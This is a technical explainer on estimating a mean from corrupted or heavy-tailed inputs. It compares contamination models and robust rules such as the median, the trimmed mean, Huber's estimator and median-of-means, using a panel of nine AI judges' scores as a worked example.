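# Estimating a mean from corrupted inputs: median-of-means, Byzantine-robust aggregation and panels of AI judges

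## What does it mean to estimate a mean from corrupted inputs?

Robust aggregation combines several numbers into one estimate that stays accurate when some of the numbers are wrong. The numbers may be sensor readings, updates sent to a server by many computers training one model, or a panel of judges' marks for a piece of work. The function that combines them is called the aggregation rule, and the most common rule by far is the average.

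Statisticians took up the problem in the 1960s, when John Tukey and Peter Huber asked how ordinary methods behave if a small share of the data does not come from the assumed distribution. Computer scientists encountered it in networks where some machines fail or lie, and again in machine learning, where an attacker can slip false examples into the training data. Panels of language models that score answers are a more recent addition and fit the theory less well.

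If nine judges score an answer from 0 to 10 and give 6, 7, 7, 8, 6, 7, 8, 7 and 7, the mean is 7. Changing the last score to 0 lowers the mean to 6.22, which is less than six of the other eight judges gave. The change is limited because scores must stay between 0 and 10. Without those limits, a last score of 844 would raise the mean to 100, and other scores could move it to any value. Kamath (2025) notes in *The Broader Landscape of Robustness in Algorithmic Statistics* that, for a sample of any size, an adversary who controls a single input can make the error of the average as large as they like.

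The goal is usually to estimate μ, the mean of the honest distribution, rather than to find the mean of the nine scores themselves. This is the average score the judging process would produce if it ran forever as intended. An input is honest if that process produced it, however noisy it is, so a judge who misreads the answer in good faith and gives it a 3 has still supplied an honest input. A corrupted input can take any value, including a plausible 6, and can result from a fault or from malice.

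An estimate can differ from μ because of random error and bias. Random error depends on which inputs happen to be drawn. For the average of n independent honest inputs with standard deviation σ, its typical size is σ/√n. The nine original scores have a standard deviation of about 0.71, which gives a random error of about 0.24. With 900 similar judges, it would be about 0.024. Bias does not shrink with more judges if the same fraction of them is corrupted. If one judge in nine gives a 0, the average stays near 6.22 with 900 judges, as it did with nine, and only the random variation around that value decreases. Kamath writes the error of many robust methods as the sum of the usual random error and a "cost of contamination".

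### What the adversary sees and may change

The maximum bias depends on who or what corrupts the inputs. The table lists five models of corruption, roughly from mild to severe. In it, α is the corrupted fraction of the n inputs and f is the number of faulty participants.

| Model | What the adversary sees | What the adversary may do | How many inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random outliers | There is no adversary | Nothing; faults strike at random | Random, αn on average |
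| Huber contamination | The honest distribution and the rule, but no inputs | Choose one distribution that supplies all corrupted inputs | Random, αn on average |
| Additive contamination | The (1−α)n honest inputs | Add any values, but leave the honest inputs alone | αn |
| Adversarial contamination | All n honest inputs | Remove chosen inputs and put any values in their place | Up to αn |
| Byzantine behaviour | In the worst case, everything, including messages between participants | Make faulty participants send anything, and different things to different recipients | Everything that f participants send |

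*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2017) mentions ordinary causes of random outliers, such as equipment failure, data entry errors and, in a medical study, a subpopulation that nobody accounted for. These outliers can badly distort an estimate, but nobody chooses them to do so, and outliers in opposite directions partly cancel.

Under Huber contamination, the corruption can also be targeted. Each input comes from the mixture (1−α)P + αQ, where P is the honest distribution and Q is a distribution the adversary chooses. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) defines the model so that Q may depend on both P and the aggregation rule, but not on the inputs, because the adversary chooses Q before they are drawn.

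*Robust Signal Detection with Quadratically Convex Orthosymmetric Constraints* (2023) notes that Huber's model fixes only the expected number of corrupted inputs, so the actual number is random. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues call the difference between a random number and a fixed one negligible, which is true for a large sample but not for nine judges. With α = 1/9, a panel of nine has about a 35% chance of no corrupted scores, about a 26% chance of two or more, and roughly a 1 in 700 chance of a corrupted majority.

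Under additive contamination, the adversary sees the honest inputs before writing the corrupted ones, but those honest inputs are still a fair random sample, which they are not under adversarial contamination. *On the Optimality of the Median-of-Means Estimator under Adversarial Contamination* (De Juan and Mazuelas, 2025) explains that honest inputs drop out at random in the additive model, whereas an adversarial attacker inspects them first and chooses which to discard.

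An adversary who can delete chosen inputs can sometimes remove all information about the mean. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) gives an example. Suppose an honest distribution has mean x, produces x with probability α, and never produces any other value twice. Without corruption, the mean can be found by drawing inputs until a value repeats. Now suppose an adversary replaces every copy of x with other numbers. The copies make up only about a fraction α of the sample, so the adversary is able to replace them all, and the sample then holds no information about the mean. An adversary who could only add inputs would have to leave the copies of x in place and could at best add another repeated value, which would leave two candidates for the mean.

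The nine scores are a milder example. An adversary who can replace any one score picks an 8 rather than a 7, and the mean drops to 6.11 instead of 6.22.

Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues worked out the smallest worst-case error achievable when estimating the mean of a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, given unlimited data and a small α. The error is about 1.25α if the adversary only adds inputs and about 2.51α if the adversary also removes them. The second figure is about twice the first because a replaced input is removed from one side of the centre and added to the other.

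*On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* (Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog, 2026) compares how many samples are needed to decide which of two known distributions produced the data when an adversary can delete samples, add them, or do both. Up to constant factors, deleting at rate α never requires more samples than adding at rate α, and doing both at rate α never requires more than adding at rate 2α. So the adversarial model is worse than the additive one mainly because it allows both at once, and a rule with some margin in α can handle the difference.

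The original papers use the term "strong contamination" differently. *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* uses it for adding inputs only, while Kamath's survey and Diakonikolas and Kane use it for replacing inputs, which is the adversarial model in the table.

Seeing the inputs first helps an adversary less when data are plentiful. *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent* (Blanc and Valiant, 2024) proves that any method that works against an adversary who must commit in advance can be made to work against one who sees the inputs first, by collecting a larger sample and running the method on a random part of it. In the proof, the size of the larger sample grows with the fourth power of n, the number of inputs the method uses, and with other factors. For nine scores that already means thousands, so the theorem is of little use to a small panel.

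Some increase in sample size is unavoidable. Blanc and Valiant give the example of estimating the size of a set of at most N items from random draws. If the adversary deletes draws without seeing them, about √N draws are enough, because the size can be estimated from the number of repeats. An adversary who sees the draws can delete the repeats, and then about N draws are needed.

Byzantine behaviour is a term from distributed computing that attributes the corruption to the participants who send the numbers, rather than to the numbers themselves. A Byzantine judge can report 0 to one collector and 10 to another. If the other eight scores are unchanged, the first collector computes a mean of 6.22 and the second a mean of 7.33, even though both did the arithmetic correctly. When a single collector takes one number from each judge, a Byzantine judge can't send conflicting scores and only contributes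 one corrupted input.

### How to compare aggregation rules

The oldest yardstick is the breakdown point, the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. For a rule T and a sample x it is

min { j/n : changing j of the inputs can make |T(x′) − T(x)| as large as one likes },

where x′ is the sample after the change. For the average the answer is 1/n, or one judge in nine, while the median and the trimmed mean hold out much longer. On a scale from 0 to 10 the definition needs care, because no estimate can leave the scale. One could ask instead how many bad scores it takes to drag the estimate all the way down to 0. For the average that number is nine out of nine, which makes the average look sturdy although a single bad score already moved it by 0.78.

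A rule can have a high breakdown point and still be wrong by a steady amount. The error floor, or asymptotic bias, is the error that remains however many inputs one collects:

floor(α) = the limit, as n → ∞, of the worst-case |μ̂ − μ|,

where μ̂ is the estimate. With corrupted inputs the floor is typically above zero for every rule, since an adversary can make two slightly different honest distributions produce the same data.

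Heavy tails are a property of the honest inputs. In a heavy-tailed distribution extreme values are far more common than in a Gaussian. A Gaussian satisfies P(|X − μ| ≥ tσ) ≤ 2e^(−t²/2), but if all one knows is that the variance is finite, the best general bound is

P(|X − μ| ≥ tσ) ≤ 1/t².

If the inputs are only known to have finite variance, as many as one in 25 can lie at least five standard deviations from the mean, against fewer than one in a million for a Gaussian. Such an input can be uncorrupted and still harm the average much as a corrupted one does. Kamath compares the error bounds that the average meets with probability 1 − δ when σ is 1. The bound is of order √(log(1/δ)/n) for Gaussian inputs and √(1/(δn)) for the worst distributions with finite variance. When δ is one in a thousand, the second expression is about 12 times the first.

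Any comparison of rules also needs a standard for the best possible result. A rule is minimax optimal if its worst-case error is the smallest achievable over a stated class of honest distributions, usually up to a constant factor. As a formula, the target is

min over rules μ̂ of ( max over distributions P in the class, and over attacks, of |μ̂ − μ_P| ),

with the error measured at failure probability δ. The class has to be part of the statement. Diakonikolas and Kane's example of the vanished mean uses distributions that nobody has restricted in any useful way, and there no rule can promise anything.

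For the class of distributions with finite variance, de Juan and Mazuelas give the optimal error under adversarial contamination as proportional to

σ ( √(log(2/δ)/n) + √α ).

The square root containing n is the random error, and σ√α is the floor. The two are equal at n = log(2/δ)/α, which is about 33 inputs when one input in nine is corrupted and the failure probability is 5%. This figure is rough because of the hidden constants, but it suggests that adding honest judges would noticeably help a panel of nine and not a panel of several hundred.

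### The two standing assumptions

Most guarantees rest on two assumptions. The first is that the fraction of corrupted inputs, α, is below 1/2. With nine judges, at most four can be corrupted, because no rule works when the majority is corrupted. Published theorems often require a smaller α. Kamath, for instance, states the guarantee for the median of Gaussian data with α below 1/3.

Someone also has to choose a value for α, and it is not always clear how much a wrong choice matters. According to Kamath, it usually makes little difference whether the method knows the true fraction. Vallinayagam and colleagues found an exception in their setting, where a test that assumes a value of α only slightly too low can become no better than blind guessing as the sample grows, because the sum of its two error probabilities approaches 1.

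The second assumption is that each honest input is X_i = μ + e_i, where μ is the true value and the errors e_i are independent with mean zero. Independence makes random error shrink like σ/√n, but judges who make the same mistakes don't have independent errors. If the errors don't have mean zero, the inputs centre on something other than the truth. Suppose all nine judges add a point for length, so that a long answer which deserves a 6 gets an average of 7. No input is corrupt under any model in the table, and even a perfect aggregation rule will return 7.

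## Why do the median and the trimmed mean survive when the average fails?

The average gives every input the same weight, so a single input moves it in proportion to how far away that input lies. The median and the trimmed mean depend first on the order of the inputs. The median of nine scores is the fifth after sorting. A trimmed mean drops the same number g of inputs from each end and averages the rest:

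X̄_g = (X_(g+1) + … + X_(n−g)) / (n − 2g),

where X_(i) is the i-th smallest input. With g = 0 this is the average, and with nine inputs and g = 4 it is the median.

When the last of the nine scores changes from 7 to 0, the sorted list becomes 0, 6, 6, 7, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8. The median, which is the fifth score, is still 7. The trimmed mean drops the 0 and one 8 and averages the other seven scores to get 6.86, while the plain average falls to 6.22. The table also includes two rules that pull extreme scores inward instead of dropping them. The Winsorized mean replaces the lowest score with the second lowest and the highest with the second highest, then averages all nine. Huber's estimator, explained below, limits how much any score can count.

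| Rule | Last score 7 | Last score 0 | Last score 844, on an unlimited scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7 | 6.22 | 100 |
| Median | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Trimmed mean, one from each end | 7 | 6.86 | 7.14 |
| Winsorized mean, one at each end | 7 | 6.89 | 7.11 |
| Huber's estimator, threshold of 2 points | 7 | 6.75 | 7.25 |

### Counting ranks

An adversary who changes j inputs can shift each position in the sorted list by at most j places. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025), in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean*, prove this by counting. At least i + j of the honest inputs are no larger than X_(i+j). After j changes, at least i inputs are still no larger than that value, so the new i-th smallest input can't exceed it. The same count from the other end gives a lower limit, and together

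X_(i−j) ≤ X′_(i) ≤ X_(i+j),

where X′ denotes the list after the changes.

For the median of nine scores, i = 5. The original scores at ranks 3 to 7 are all 7, so an adversary who changes one or two scores can't move the median. Three changes can move it to 6 or 8. Four can't move it further, because 6 and 8 are the lowest and highest original scores. With five changes, the adversary controls most of the scores and can move the median anywhere. The median's breakdown point is therefore 5/9, and it approaches 1/2 as n grows.

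The same inequality covers the trimmed mean. If j is at most g, every input left after trimming lies between two honest inputs. The result then lies between two lopsided trimmed means of the honest sample. One omits the g − j lowest and g + j highest inputs, and the other omits the g + j lowest and g − j highest. For nine scores with g = 1 and one corrupted score, the limits are 6.71 and 7.29. An adversary reaches 6.71 by replacing an 8, rather than a 7, with a 0. But if g + 1 corrupted inputs lie at the same end, one remains after trimming and can move the estimate arbitrarily far. The breakdown point is therefore (g + 1)/n, which is two judges in nine here and close to the share trimmed from each end in a large sample.

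These counts keep the estimate within the range of the honest inputs, but it can still be inaccurate. If honest scores run from 2 to 9, four corrupted judges out of nine can push the median as low as 2 or as high as 9.

### Contamination too mild to notice

Wild values like 844 are easy to spot. In 1960 John Tukey studied contamination that is much harder to see. *Robust Estimation* (Hampel, 1973) summarises the results. In Tukey's model, most inputs come from a Gaussian with standard deviation 1, and a fraction α, between 0 and 10%, come from a Gaussian with the same centre but standard deviation 3. Even at 10%, fewer than one input in 200 lies more than six standard deviations from the centre.

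Tukey compared rules by their efficiency, which is the variance of the best possible estimate divided by the variance of the rule's estimate, for large samples. A rule with 70% efficiency needs 100 inputs to be as accurate as the best rule is with 70. The average is fully efficient when α is 0, but its efficiency falls to about 70% when α is 10%. A trimmed mean that drops 6% of the inputs from each end stays above about 95% over the whole range. Hampel ranks the average below the median at α = 10%, although the standard formulas give both a variance of about 1.80/n.

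Measures of spread are even more sensitive to contamination. For exactly Gaussian data, the mean absolute deviation is only 88% as efficient as the standard deviation, and Ronald Fisher used this fact to argue for the standard deviation. In Tukey's model, 0.18% contamination is enough to make the mean absolute deviation more efficient.

Contamination of around 10% does occur in real data. Hampel concludes that 5 to 10% of wrong values "seem to be the rule rather than the exception". His evidence includes a spot check in a clinic that found gross errors in 8 to 12% of the medical data, and a comparison of seismograph readings that found 5% certain and 2% suspected errors. These are scattered reports about data that people recorded by hand, so they give no figure for other sources.

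### Huber's compromise

The average is the value T that minimises the sum of the squared distances (x_i − T)², and the median minimises the sum of the absolute distances |x_i − T|. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a loss that is quadratic for small distances and linear for large ones. For a distance r and a threshold c,

ρ(r) = r²/2 if |r| ≤ c,
ρ(r) = c|r| − c²/2 if |r| > c.

When c is very large, every distance falls in the quadratic part and the estimate is the average. As c shrinks towards zero, the estimate approaches the median.

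Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives Σ ψ(x_i − T) = 0, where ψ(r) equals r between −c and c, −c below that range and c above it. In the nine-score example with c = 2, the eight honest scores contribute 56 − 8T and the zero contributes −2, so T = 6.75. If T were the average, the zero would contribute its full distance, −T, instead of −2.

The equation also shows why the estimate stays near the honest inputs until half the inputs are corrupt. If T lay far above every honest input, the n − j honest inputs would contribute −(n − j)c in total, and the j corrupted ones could contribute at most +jc. These can't balance if j is less than n/2.

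Huber also derived the best threshold for a given level of contamination. He assumed that a fraction 1 − α of the inputs come from a Gaussian and the rest from any symmetric distribution, and he minimised the largest variance the estimate could have in large samples. The hardest distribution to deal with turns out to be Gaussian in the middle and exponential beyond c. Since its total probability must be 1, c has to satisfy

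2φ(c)/c − 2Φ(−c) = α/(1 − α),

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. The threshold is about 1.95 standard deviations when α is 1%, 1.40 when it is 5% and 1.14 when it is 10%. The symmetry assumption matters a great deal. Corrupted inputs that all lie on one side cause bias, which a criterion based on variance ignores.

In practice, setting the threshold also requires an estimate of the standard deviation, and an outlier can inflate the usual estimate. A common substitute is the median deviation, the median of the distances |x_i − median|, but it can fail on coarse scales. Five of the original nine scores are exactly 7, so their median deviation and the threshold are both 0, and Huber's estimator becomes the median.

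### How much can one input move an estimate?

The breakdown point describes the corruption that ruins a rule. For small amounts of corruption, Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, uses what is essentially a derivative. If T(F) is the value a rule gives for the distribution F, and Δ_x is a distribution that always produces x, the influence function is

IF(x) = the limit, as t → 0, of [ T((1 − t)F + tΔ_x) − T(F) ] / t.

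Roughly, it measures how much a small share of inputs at x changes the estimate, per unit of that share.

An input x has influence x − μ on the average, which has no limit. Its influence on the median of Gaussian data is +1.25σ if x is above the centre and −1.25σ if it is below, so an input of 10,000 has no more effect than one just above the centre. Adding a small fraction α of inputs that all lie above the centre shifts the median by about 1.25ασ. This equals the smallest worst-case error that Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues found against an adversary who only adds inputs.

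A wild value still affects a trimmed mean after the rule drops it, because it changes which other values are kept. When a 0 enters the nine scores, trimming removes the 0 instead of one of the honest 6s, so that 6 now counts towards the mean. For symmetric data, a value's influence grows linearly with its distance from the centre up to the cut-off and stays constant beyond it, as it does for Huber's estimator. For Gaussian data, the maximum influence is 1.83σ when the rule trims 5% from each end, 1.60σ at 10% and 1.35σ at 25%.

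Other estimators let a value's influence fall back to zero when it is very distant. In 1970 and 1971 a group at Princeton that included Tukey, Huber and Hampel compared about 70 estimators on about 20 distributions, mostly with samples of 20. According to Hampel, trimmed means and Huber's estimators did well, but they were less efficient than the estimators with falling influence when there were very distant outliers. Tukey then tested the common practice of rejecting outliers with a fixed rule and averaging the rest. This did about as well as the best alternatives when the bad values were clearly separate. It did considerably worse when the distribution had somewhat more mass in its flanks than a Gaussian, where any line between good and bad values is artificial.

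Influence describes the effect of a vanishingly small amount of contamination. One corrupted judge in nine is about 11% of the panel, so the rank counts are more reliable at that size.

### What the median costs

When the inputs are Gaussian and none are corrupt, the median is less precise than the average. Its variance in large samples is approximately 1/(4n f(m)²), where f(m) is the density of the inputs at their median m. For a Gaussian this equals πσ²/(2n), while the average has a variance of σ²/n. The median's efficiency is the average's variance divided by its own, which is 2/π, or about 64%. Efficiency is slightly higher in small samples. With nine inputs it is about 67%, so the median is roughly as precise as an average of six. A mean that trims 10% from each end has an efficiency of about 95%.

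On real data, the median and the trimmed mean can be more precise than the average. Hampel reanalysed ten measurements from 1905, the differences in extra sleep that ten patients gained from two drugs. Textbooks had long used them as an example of Gaussian data. Nine of the differences lie between 0 and 2.4 hours, and the tenth is 4.6 hours. The average is 1.58, the median is 1.30, and the mean after trimming 20% from each end is 1.33. The 95% confidence interval for the trimmed mean, from 0.87 to 1.79, is about half as long as the one for the average, from 0.70 to 2.46. The interval for the median, from 0.8 to 2.4, is also slightly shorter than the one for the average.

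Skewed data cause a more basic problem, because there the median estimates a different quantity. Suppose that 60% of honest judges would give an answer an 8, 20% would give it a 6, and 20% would give it a 1 because they notice a serious mistake. Nobody is corrupt, yet the rules disagree about the answer even with unlimited judges:

| Rule | Value with unlimited honest judges |
|---|---|
| Average | 6.2 |
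| Trimmed mean, 10% from each end | 6.63 |
| Trimmed mean, 20% from each end | 7.33 |
| Median | 8 |

A larger panel makes the median more likely to be 8, which is 1.8 points off if the target is μ. A mean and a median never differ by more than one standard deviation, but here that is 2.7 points, which is large on a ten-point scale. Median-of-means averages the scores in blocks and then takes the median of the block averages, partly because averaging reduces the skew.

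Whether the gap counts as an error depends on what the panel is for. Hampel objects to the assumption that statisticians always want the expected value of the observations, "however wrong they be", since they often want a typical value from the bulk of the data. He also accepts that robust methods don't suit some problems, such as estimating a mean income, where the few very large values are real and belong in the answer. The 1s in the example are also real scores, but they look exactly like corrupted ones, so a rule that protects the estimate from dishonest 1s also discards honest ones.

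### Trimming against an adversary

The error that trimming causes in honest data depends on how much the rule trims. If a rule removes a total share ξ of a distribution from its two ends, the mean of what remains differs from μ by at most

σ√ξ / (1 − ξ),

as Oliveira and colleagues show. The rule should therefore trim enough to remove the corruption and little more.

Lugosi and Mendelson (2019), in *Robust multivariate mean estimation*, turned this into a guarantee under adversarial contamination. Their procedure for single numbers takes 2N inputs:

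1. Split the inputs into two halves of N.
2. Compute ε = 8α + 12 log(4/δ)/N.
3. Sort one half and take the inputs at ranks εN and (1 − ε)N as the lower and upper cut-offs.
4. In the other half, replace every input below the lower cut-off with that cut-off, and every input above the upper one with the upper one. Average the results.

This rule is closer to a Winsorized mean than to a trimmed mean, because it moves extreme inputs instead of deleting them. The split keeps the cut-offs independent of the honest inputs that the rule averages. With the cut-offs applied, every input lies in a bounded interval, so corrupting a few inputs can shift the average only by a limited amount.

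If the honest distribution has finite variance, then with probability 1 − δ the error is within a constant factor of the optimal error given earlier, whose floor is σ√α. For sub-Gaussian data, whose tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's up to constants, the floor is σα√(log(1/α)) instead. When α is 1%, this lowers the floor from 0.1σ to about 0.02σ, ignoring constants.

The constants are large. One explicit version of the theorem bounds the error by 10σ√ε, or 2.8σ when α is 1%, even with unlimited data. The procedure also can't be run on a small panel, because the lower cut-off stays below the upper one only if ε is less than 1/2. This requires α to be below 1/16 and, with δ = 5%, takes more than 210 inputs even when none are corrupted. De Juan and Mazuelas quote a higher tolerance for the trimmed mean, α ≤ 0.13, but the cut-offs in this version would cross before α reached 0.13.

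The rule also needs δ and an upper bound on α. If the user's bound is too high, the guarantee still holds with that bound in place of the true α, but it allows a larger error. A bound that is too low is more dangerous. When the second term of ε is small, an adversary who controls more than four times the assumed share of inputs can put all the corrupted inputs in the half that sets the cut-offs, and then choose a cut-off at will.

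For Gaussian data the median does slightly better than this. Kamath gives its error as order σ(1/√n + α), without the factor √(log(1/α)). That factor arises because the trimmed mean discards fewer inputs as α falls, so its cut-offs move outward and a corrupted input can lie further from the mean without being removed. Trimming a fixed quarter from each end would eliminate the factor but leave a permanent bias in skewed data.

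Oliveira and colleagues later obtained comparable results for the ordinary trimmed mean, without splitting the sample. Their rule drops

g = ⌊αn⌋ + ⌈log(4/δ)⌉

inputs from each end, where the brackets round down and up. With 100 inputs, α = 5% and δ = 5%, it drops ten from each end. The error is optimal up to a constant, and this remains true for distributions with infinite variance, although there it shrinks more slowly as n grows. The same choice of g works for all these distributions, so the user doesn't need to know how heavy the tails are. They do still need a value for α, and Oliveira and colleagues leave open whether that is avoidable. For nine judges with one corrupted and δ = 5%, the formula asks for six from each end, or twelve scores out of nine.

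Their results without corruption explain what trimming achieves against heavy tails alone. For data with finite variance, dropping ⌈x²/2⌉ inputs from each end gives

P( |X̄_g − μ| > (12.2 + 9.7x)σ/√n ) ≤ 4e^(−x²/2)

for a range of x that widens with n. The number to drop depends on the confidence level and not on n, so the trimmed share shrinks to nothing in a large sample, and the bias shrinks with it. The general bound only improves on the basic guarantee for the plain average when δ is below roughly 1 in 3,000. If the data have slightly more than a finite variance and n is large enough, the expression in brackets drops to 1 + x, close to the best possible. Oliveira and colleagues concede that the constants in some of these sharper results are too large to be of practical use.

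*Improved Concentration for Mean Estimators via Shrinkage* (2025) treats the trimmed mean as one of a family of estimators that start from a preliminary estimate and weight each input by its distance from that estimate. The trimmed mean gives a weight of 1 to inputs within a cut-off distance and 0 to the rest, and the paper's analysis recovers its optimal rates under adversarial contamination and infinite variance. The analysis also allows the preliminary estimate to come from the same sample, so the user doesn't have to set aside half the inputs to compute it.

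## How does median-of-means work, and what does it guarantee?

Median-of-means combines the average with the median in three steps:

1. Split the n inputs at random into k blocks of m inputs each.
2. Average the inputs in each block.
3. Return the median of the k averages.

With one block the result is the average, and with n blocks it is the plain median. Between these extremes, averaging reduces skew because averages of independent inputs are closer to symmetric than the inputs, and the median of a symmetric distribution equals its mean. *Uniform bounds for robust mean estimators* (Minsker, 2018) builds a family of estimators on this fact.

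The skewed panel described earlier, with a mean of 6.2 and a median of 8, shows how quickly it works. With an unlimited number of blocks, median-of-means returns:

| Judges per block | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8 |
| 3 | 6.67 |
| 9 | 6.22 |

Blocks of nine remove almost all of the bias, but the method also needs many blocks, and therefore many times nine judges.

### Where the method comes from

Diakonikolas, Kane and Pensia (2021), in *Outlier Robust Mean Estimation with Subgaussian Rates via Stability*, credit the median-of-means principle to three works on different problems. Arkadi Nemirovsky and David Yudin described it in their 1983 book, *Problem Complexity and Method Efficiency in Optimization*. They wanted to minimise functions using noisy measurements while keeping the chance of a large error very small.

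Mark Jerrum, Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani (1986) studied approximate counting, where a randomised algorithm estimates the size of a set too large to list. If each run gives a good estimate with probability 3/4, the median of many runs is bad only if about half of them are bad, which quickly becomes unlikely as runs are added. In the 1990s, Noga Alon, Yossi Matias and Mario Szegedy estimated statistics of a long data stream, such as the sum of the squared frequencies of its items, without storing the stream. Their basic estimate had the right mean but a large variance, so they ran many copies, averaged them in groups to lower the variance, and took the median of the group averages to make failure rare.

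These authors wanted protection from unlucky randomness in their own algorithms or measurements, not from an adversary. The standard guarantee for median-of-means also protects against bad luck, and it assumes that no input has been corrupted.

### The guarantee in three steps

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (Lugosi and Mendelson, 2019) gives a short proof of the median-of-means guarantee that requires only independent inputs with finite variance.

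Start with a single block. Its average has mean μ and standard deviation σ/√m. By Chebyshev's inequality, it misses μ by more than two of its standard deviations with probability at most 1/4:

P( |block average − μ| > 2σ/√m ) ≤ 1/4.

The median of the block averages can miss by more than 2σ/√m only if at least half of the blocks do. The blocks are independent, so the number that miss is at most a binomial count with k trials and probability 1/4. On average no more than a quarter of them miss, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that half do:

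P( at least k/2 blocks miss ) ≤ exp(−2k(1/4)²) = exp(−k/8).

To make this probability at most δ, take k = 8 log(1/δ), rounded up. Each block then holds m = n/k inputs, and 2σ/√m becomes

σ √( 32 log(1/δ) / n ).

A failure probability δ of 5% requires 24 blocks, and one of 0.1% requires 56. The number of blocks depends on δ but not on n, so adding inputs makes the blocks larger.

The proof overestimates the chance of failure because it counts misses above and below μ together, although only misses on the same side can combine to move the median. Hoeffding's inequality is also loose for so few blocks. Using exact binomial probabilities instead shows that nine blocks are enough for δ = 5% and 33 for δ = 0.1%, which reduces the error bound by 39% and 23% respectively.

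### When it beats the average

Chebyshev's inequality bounds the error of the average by σ/√(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. At δ = 5%, this bound is 4.5σ/√n, compared with 9.8σ/√n for median-of-means. At δ = 0.1%, the bound for the average rises to 31.6σ/√n, while the bound for median-of-means rises only to 14.9σ/√n. The two bounds are equal at a δ of about 0.6%, so the average has the better guarantee at everyday confidence levels, even with heavy tails, and median-of-means has the better guarantee when δ is smaller.

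For example, suppose that honest inputs are 0, except that one in a million is 1,000. The mean is 0.001 and the standard deviation is almost exactly 1. About one in a thousand samples of 1,000 inputs contains a single 1,000, which makes the sample's average 1. The error is then about 31.6 times σ/√n, roughly the maximum that Chebyshev's inequality allows at δ = 0.1%. With median-of-means, the large input changes only one block's average, so the median stays at 0, which is 0.001 from the mean.

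Rare failures matter most when somebody makes many estimates and relies on all of them. *Challenging the empirical mean and empirical variance* (Catoni, 2010) gives the example of choosing 10 parameters out of 100 by estimating the performance of all 1.7 × 10¹³ or so combinations. If each estimate fails with probability at most 3 × 10⁻¹⁵, the chance that any of them fails is at most about 5%. At that failure probability, the error bound is about 33σ/√n for median-of-means and almost 19 million σ/√n for the average.

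If all we know about a distribution is that its variance is finite, no method can improve on median-of-means by more than a constant factor. Lugosi and Mendelson reproduce a proof that for every estimator there is a distribution for which the error exceeds σ√(log(1/δ)/n) with probability at least δ, provided that δ is not extremely small for the sample size. The error bound for median-of-means is about 5.7 times this lower bound.

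On uncorrupted Gaussian data, median-of-means is less precise than the sample mean. With many large blocks, its variance approaches that of the sample median, which is equivalent to losing about 36% of the sample.

The user must also choose δ before computing the estimate, because k depends on it, so two people who want different confidence levels will get different estimates from the same data. Lugosi and Mendelson show that, without further assumptions, no single estimator has an error of order σ√(log(1/δ)/n) over a wide range of δ for all distributions with finite variance. If the third moment is also finite, setting k to a suitable multiple of √n gives one estimate that works for many confidence levels.

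### Estimators with smaller constants

Catoni found an estimator with nearly the best possible constant. For an estimate T, Catoni replaces each deviation x_i − T with a function that grows much more slowly, and solves

Σ ψ( λ(x_i − T) ) = 0, where ψ(x) = log(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

Near zero, ψ(x) is about equal to x, so ordinary inputs count as they do in the average. Far from zero it grows like a logarithm, so an input with λ(x_i − T) = 100 counts as 8.5. The proof uses the fact that e^ψ(x) is never more than 1 + x + x²/2. The expected value of e^ψ(x) therefore has an upper limit that depends only on the mean and the variance, which gives an error bound as strong as for Gaussian data without any assumption about the tails.

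The equation resembles the one for Huber's estimator, but Catoni uses it for a different purpose and limits the influence of inputs only when they are much farther from the estimate. Huber's threshold is between one and two standard deviations for contamination of 1 to 10%. Catoni's scale 1/λ grows with the sample size and is about 12 standard deviations for 1,000 inputs and a 5% chance of failure. Catoni's estimator therefore stays close to the average and estimates the true mean even when the data are skewed. In Catoni's simulations with samples of 100 to 2,000 from mixtures of two or three Gaussians, the estimator's confidence intervals were over 25% narrower than those for the average.

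To set λ, the user needs the variance or an upper limit on it. A limit that is too high makes the guaranteed error larger. When no limit is available, Catoni computes confidence intervals for a series of assumed variances and takes the middle of the smallest interval that overlaps all the larger ones.

Minsker connects this estimator with median-of-means by applying a loss like Huber's to the block averages. The result is an estimator like Catoni's when each block holds one input and the loss has a very high threshold. It is close to median-of-means when the blocks are large and the threshold is about one standard deviation of a block average.

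Lee and Valiant (2020), in *Optimal Sub-Gaussian Mean Estimation in R*, removed the need to know the variance. Their estimator uses median-of-means only as a starting point:

1. Compute median-of-means with log(1/δ) blocks and call the result κ.
2. Assign each input a discarded share of min(a(x_i − κ)², 1), and choose a so that the shares add up to (1/3) log(1/δ).
3. Average all the inputs, with κ in place of the discarded part of each.

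The total discarded is equivalent to one input at δ = 5% and 2.3 inputs at δ = 0.1%, whatever the sample size. The factor of 1/3 comes from the skew of rare events. If inputs are almost always 0 and occasionally 1, the number of 1s roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which is skewed to the right. The range of plausible counts is centred about (1/3) log(1/δ) above the expected count, and discarding that amount moves the centre back to the expected count.

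The nine judges' scores from the opening example illustrate the steps, although they are far too few for the theorem to apply. When the last score is 0 and δ is 5%, the three blocks have averages of 6.67, 7 and 5, so κ, their median, is 6.67. The rule discards 90% of the 0, about 4% of each 8 and less than 1% of each other score. The result is 6.88, compared with 6.22 for the average of all nine scores.

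The next table compares the error bounds for large samples, in units of σ/√n. The figures for Lee and Valiant are what their bound approaches as δ and log(1/δ)/n both go to zero, so they aren't guarantees at the table's two values of δ.

| Rule | What the user must supply | δ = 5% | δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | Nothing | 4.5 | 31.6 |
| Median-of-means | δ | 9.8 | 14.9 |
| Catoni's estimator | δ and a limit on the variance | 2.7 | 3.9 |
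| Lee and Valiant's estimator | δ | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Average, if the inputs are Gaussian | Nothing | 2.0 | 3.3 |

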